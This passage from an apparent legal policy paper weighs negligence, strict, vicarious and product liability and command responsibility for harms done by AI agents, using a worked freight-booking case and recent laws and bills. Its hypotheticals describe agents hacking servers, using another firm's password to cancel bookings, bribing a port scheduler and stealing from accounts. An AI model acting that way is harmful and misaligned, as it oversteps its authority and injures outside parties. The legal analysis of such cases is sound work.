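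The group first considered negligence. A company in Y's position could foresee that carelessness might harm Z and its customers, but Y's relationship with them might have been too distant to create a duty of care. If so distant a relationship were enough, Y might owe a duty to the whole world. The browser tool had worked correctly, so its supplier was at fault only if it should have blocked the attack. Members proposed judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", and doubted that such a user should have to watch her assistant constantly. Y should have tested how reliably the agent followed instructions, and the model's developer should have disclosed any weaknesses it knew of.

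Even if someone had been careless, hacking by a personal assistant might be too remote a consequence for damages. The group also accepted that everyone might have taken reasonable care, in which case Z and its customers would get nothing.

Members disagreed about several parts of this analysis:

- **Foreseeability.** Some thought the law needs only a foreseeable *type* of harm. The owner of a trading agent might not foresee that it would steal from other accounts, but would foresee financial loss. Others went further and said that everyone now knows agents are unpredictable, so anyone who uses one accepts the risk. The paper replies that foreseeing "the unforeseen" is too vague unless it refers to a defined type of harm.
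- **Proof.** Some considered the difficulty of tracing a fault to be an ordinary problem that judges could manage. Others thought AI was in a league of its own.
- **Developers.** Some expected them to guard only against general risks, because they cannot anticipate every use. Others thought they should do more, because they control the model.

Strict liability divided the group too. One version would let victims claim from any of several companies, which would then argue among themselves about their shares. Another would make one company pay first and let it recover the money from the rest. Supporters liked that victims would not have to make sense of the technology. Opponents feared open-ended liability and pointed out that a company that had invested in safeguards would pay the same as one that had not. Other members answered that even a careful company had chosen to release something it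 knew to be unpredictable.

The objection about safeguards is weaker than it sounds, because a careful company has fewer accidents, even though it pays the same for each one. The freight company's precautions would reduce the total it pays by 98%.

As a compromise, the group discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer cases, capping damages, or covering only victims within one or two "hops" of the agent. A one-hop limit would presumably compensate Z, whose servers the agent attacked, but might exclude the customers who suffered identity theft. A cap on damages would be fairer because those customers have the least power to protect themselves.

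Most members thought the common law could deal with many cases involving agents, although claimants would face serious practical difficulties. The group included employees of Google, Meta and OpenAI, which have a stake in the answer, but the paper says it does not represent the positions of members' institutions.

Command responsibility would do no better for Z, who would still be unpaid. The agent's conduct would be a crime if a human did it, and its reasoning is unusually clear evidence of that. Y probably had some power to stop the agent, but nothing in the case suggests Y had any warning, so Y would also go unpunished for this first attack. If Y received a report of the attack and changed nothing, command responsibility would become a serious possibility for the next one.

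### Four versions of the freight case

The table applies the rules to four versions of the cancelled bookings. In the last version, the freight company has also ignored its test results, but has only $50,000. The table assumes that the law compensates this kind of financial loss, although it often does not, as explained above. Command responsibility here means the adapted rule, with a conduct-only offence, the "had reason to know" standard and a limited duty to inquire.

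| Rule | Deployer ignored the test result | Tests showed nothing and deployer took care | Developer knew and did not say | Deployer cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility | Deployer guilty if the missing safeguard would very probably have worked | Nobody guilty | Nobody guilty, unless the developer's silence is a separate offence | Deployer guilty, and perhaps a senior manager |
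| Negligence | Deployer pays | Victim bears the loss | Developer probably pays for failing to warn | Victim collects $50,000 |
| Vicarious liability, with Diamantis's test | Deployer pays | Deployer pays | Deployer pays, then may sue the developer | Victim collects $50,000 |
| Product liability | Developer pays if the model was defective | Developer pays if a safer design was feasible | Developer probably pays | Developer pays if the model was defective |
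| Strict liability for deployers | Deployer pays | Deployer pays | Deployer pays, then may sue the developer | Victim collects $50,000 |
| Strict liability for developers | Developer pays | Developer pays | Developer pays | Developer pays in full |

In the first version, applying command responsibility on the first day risks going too far. Two odd results in 5,000 tests, followed by one cancellation, are a good reason to make the company pay for the damage, but they are rather weak grounds for a conviction. A conviction would be much easier to defend after ten days of logged incidents. Negligence can deal with both situations because a civil court doesn't have to decide whether the company deserves condemnation.

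In the second version, the freight company was careful, so convicting it would be overreach, but the other firm has still lost $600,000 through no fault of its own. Vicarious liability is the better rule for that loss. The freight company chose to use the agents, profits from them, and can spread the cost over 20,000 tasks a day, while the other firm had no say in the decision to use them.

In the third version, the developer is the most blameworthy party, but command responsibility may not hold it liable because it had little control over the freight company's systems. Negligence makes the developer directly liable. Under vicarious liability, the developer bears the loss only if the freight company pays first and then recovers the money from it, which the developer's contract may prevent. IMDA's group expected stronger companies to use their terms of service to shift losses to weaker ones.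 However, a contract does not bind outsiders, so a disclaimer in the developer's terms would not normally stop the other firm from suing.

In the fourth version, the victim wins under most of the civil rules but collects only about 8% of its loss. A criminal fine could reduce that further by drawing on the same $50,000, so the statute should put compensation first, as English sentencing law does. The owner of a company with no assets has little to fear from a judgment for damages, so command responsibility has the advantage of exposing a senior manager to prison.

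Strict liability for developers would pay the victim in full, but it would leave the freight company with little reason to move its credentials. Requiring deployers to have money available is more promising. *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) describes the legal scholar Eric Alston's proposal for automated penalties backed by bonds. Alston designed it mainly for harms that emerge from interactions among many agents whose owners can't be reached, perhaps because they are anonymous or abroad, but he would extend it to businesses with too little capital.

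A $600,000 bond would cover one serious cancellation. Without precautions, the freight company would expect one every 12 or 13 days, so anyone who guaranteed its losses would charge at least $48,000 a day for that risk alone. The guarantor would presumably tell the company to spend $500 a day to move the credentials. Moving them would reduce the expected loss to $9,600 a day, and the company would have a financial reason to act before anyone was harmed.

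A proposal in Lawfare would instead make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what one of them could pay. It is modeled on the funds that protect customers when an American insurer fails. Joint liability might encourage those companies to watch one another, but it would not help the victim of a small deployer.

The comparison reverses in a near miss, when the agent's actions cause no loss. If the port restores all 300 bookings before anyone loses money, the other firm has no claim under any of the civil rules, and Weil's punitive damages would also require some harm. The adapted form of command responsibility can still apply because it depends on what the agent did. It can also punish a company for hiding an incident, whereas victims often never bring a civil claim because they don't know whom to sue.

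### Where the law stands

California has gone furthest in barring defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Its statute AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it covers both deployers and developers. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or say that someone else was partly at fault. In the second version of the freight case, the company could not blame its agent, but it could still show that it had taken reasonable care, and it would probably defeat a negligence claim.

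A German court ruled in June 2026 that Google was liable for the summaries its AI writes above search results. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the judges rejected the arguments that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly. They called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The ruling is close to Diamantis's idea because the court attributed the system's output to the company without looking for a careless employee. But the case concerned published statements, for which the law has long held publishers responsible, and Google both developed and deployed the system. The ruling is therefore limited authority on the liability of a company whose agent runs on another developer's model and takes actions such as cancelling a booking.

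The Trump administration wants to rely on existing liability law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build. The legal experts in the article doubted that current law does this. One of them, Weil, said an agent might behave in ways that would be criminal in a person while existing law left nobody liable. This describes criminal law fairly but exaggerates the gap in civil law if the company was careless. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, considers the remaining gaps most serious for model developers.

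Members of Congress have proposed two quite different remedies. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Stanciuc describes the developer's part as a duty to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking abilities, which would be a fault-based standard. An "operator" presumably includes a deployer such as the freight company, and using another firm's password without permission is a form of hacking. The bill would not cover other harms, such as the bribing of a port scheduler with a gift card.

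Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act focuses on developers. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue them. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

| Measure | Status | Developers | Deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Covered | Covered |
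| German ruling on AI summaries | Decided in June 2026 | Google held both roles | Google held both roles |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products released after 9 December 2026 | Covered as manufacturers | Only if they build or substantially modify the system |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Introduced by 1 October 2026 | Covered for hacking | Covered for hacking, as operators |
| Trahan's CLAIM Act | Draft released in October 2026 | Covered, even if careful | Not the target |

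The two American proposals would treat the freight company very differently. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, it could be a defendant alongside the developer. Trahan's draft would strengthen the other firm's claim against the developer, which probably has more money, but not its claim against the freight company, which left the password within reach. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that until Congress passes a law, suing is one of the main ways to get redress. To succeed, the other firm would have to prove negligence and persuade a judge to compensate a purely financial loss.
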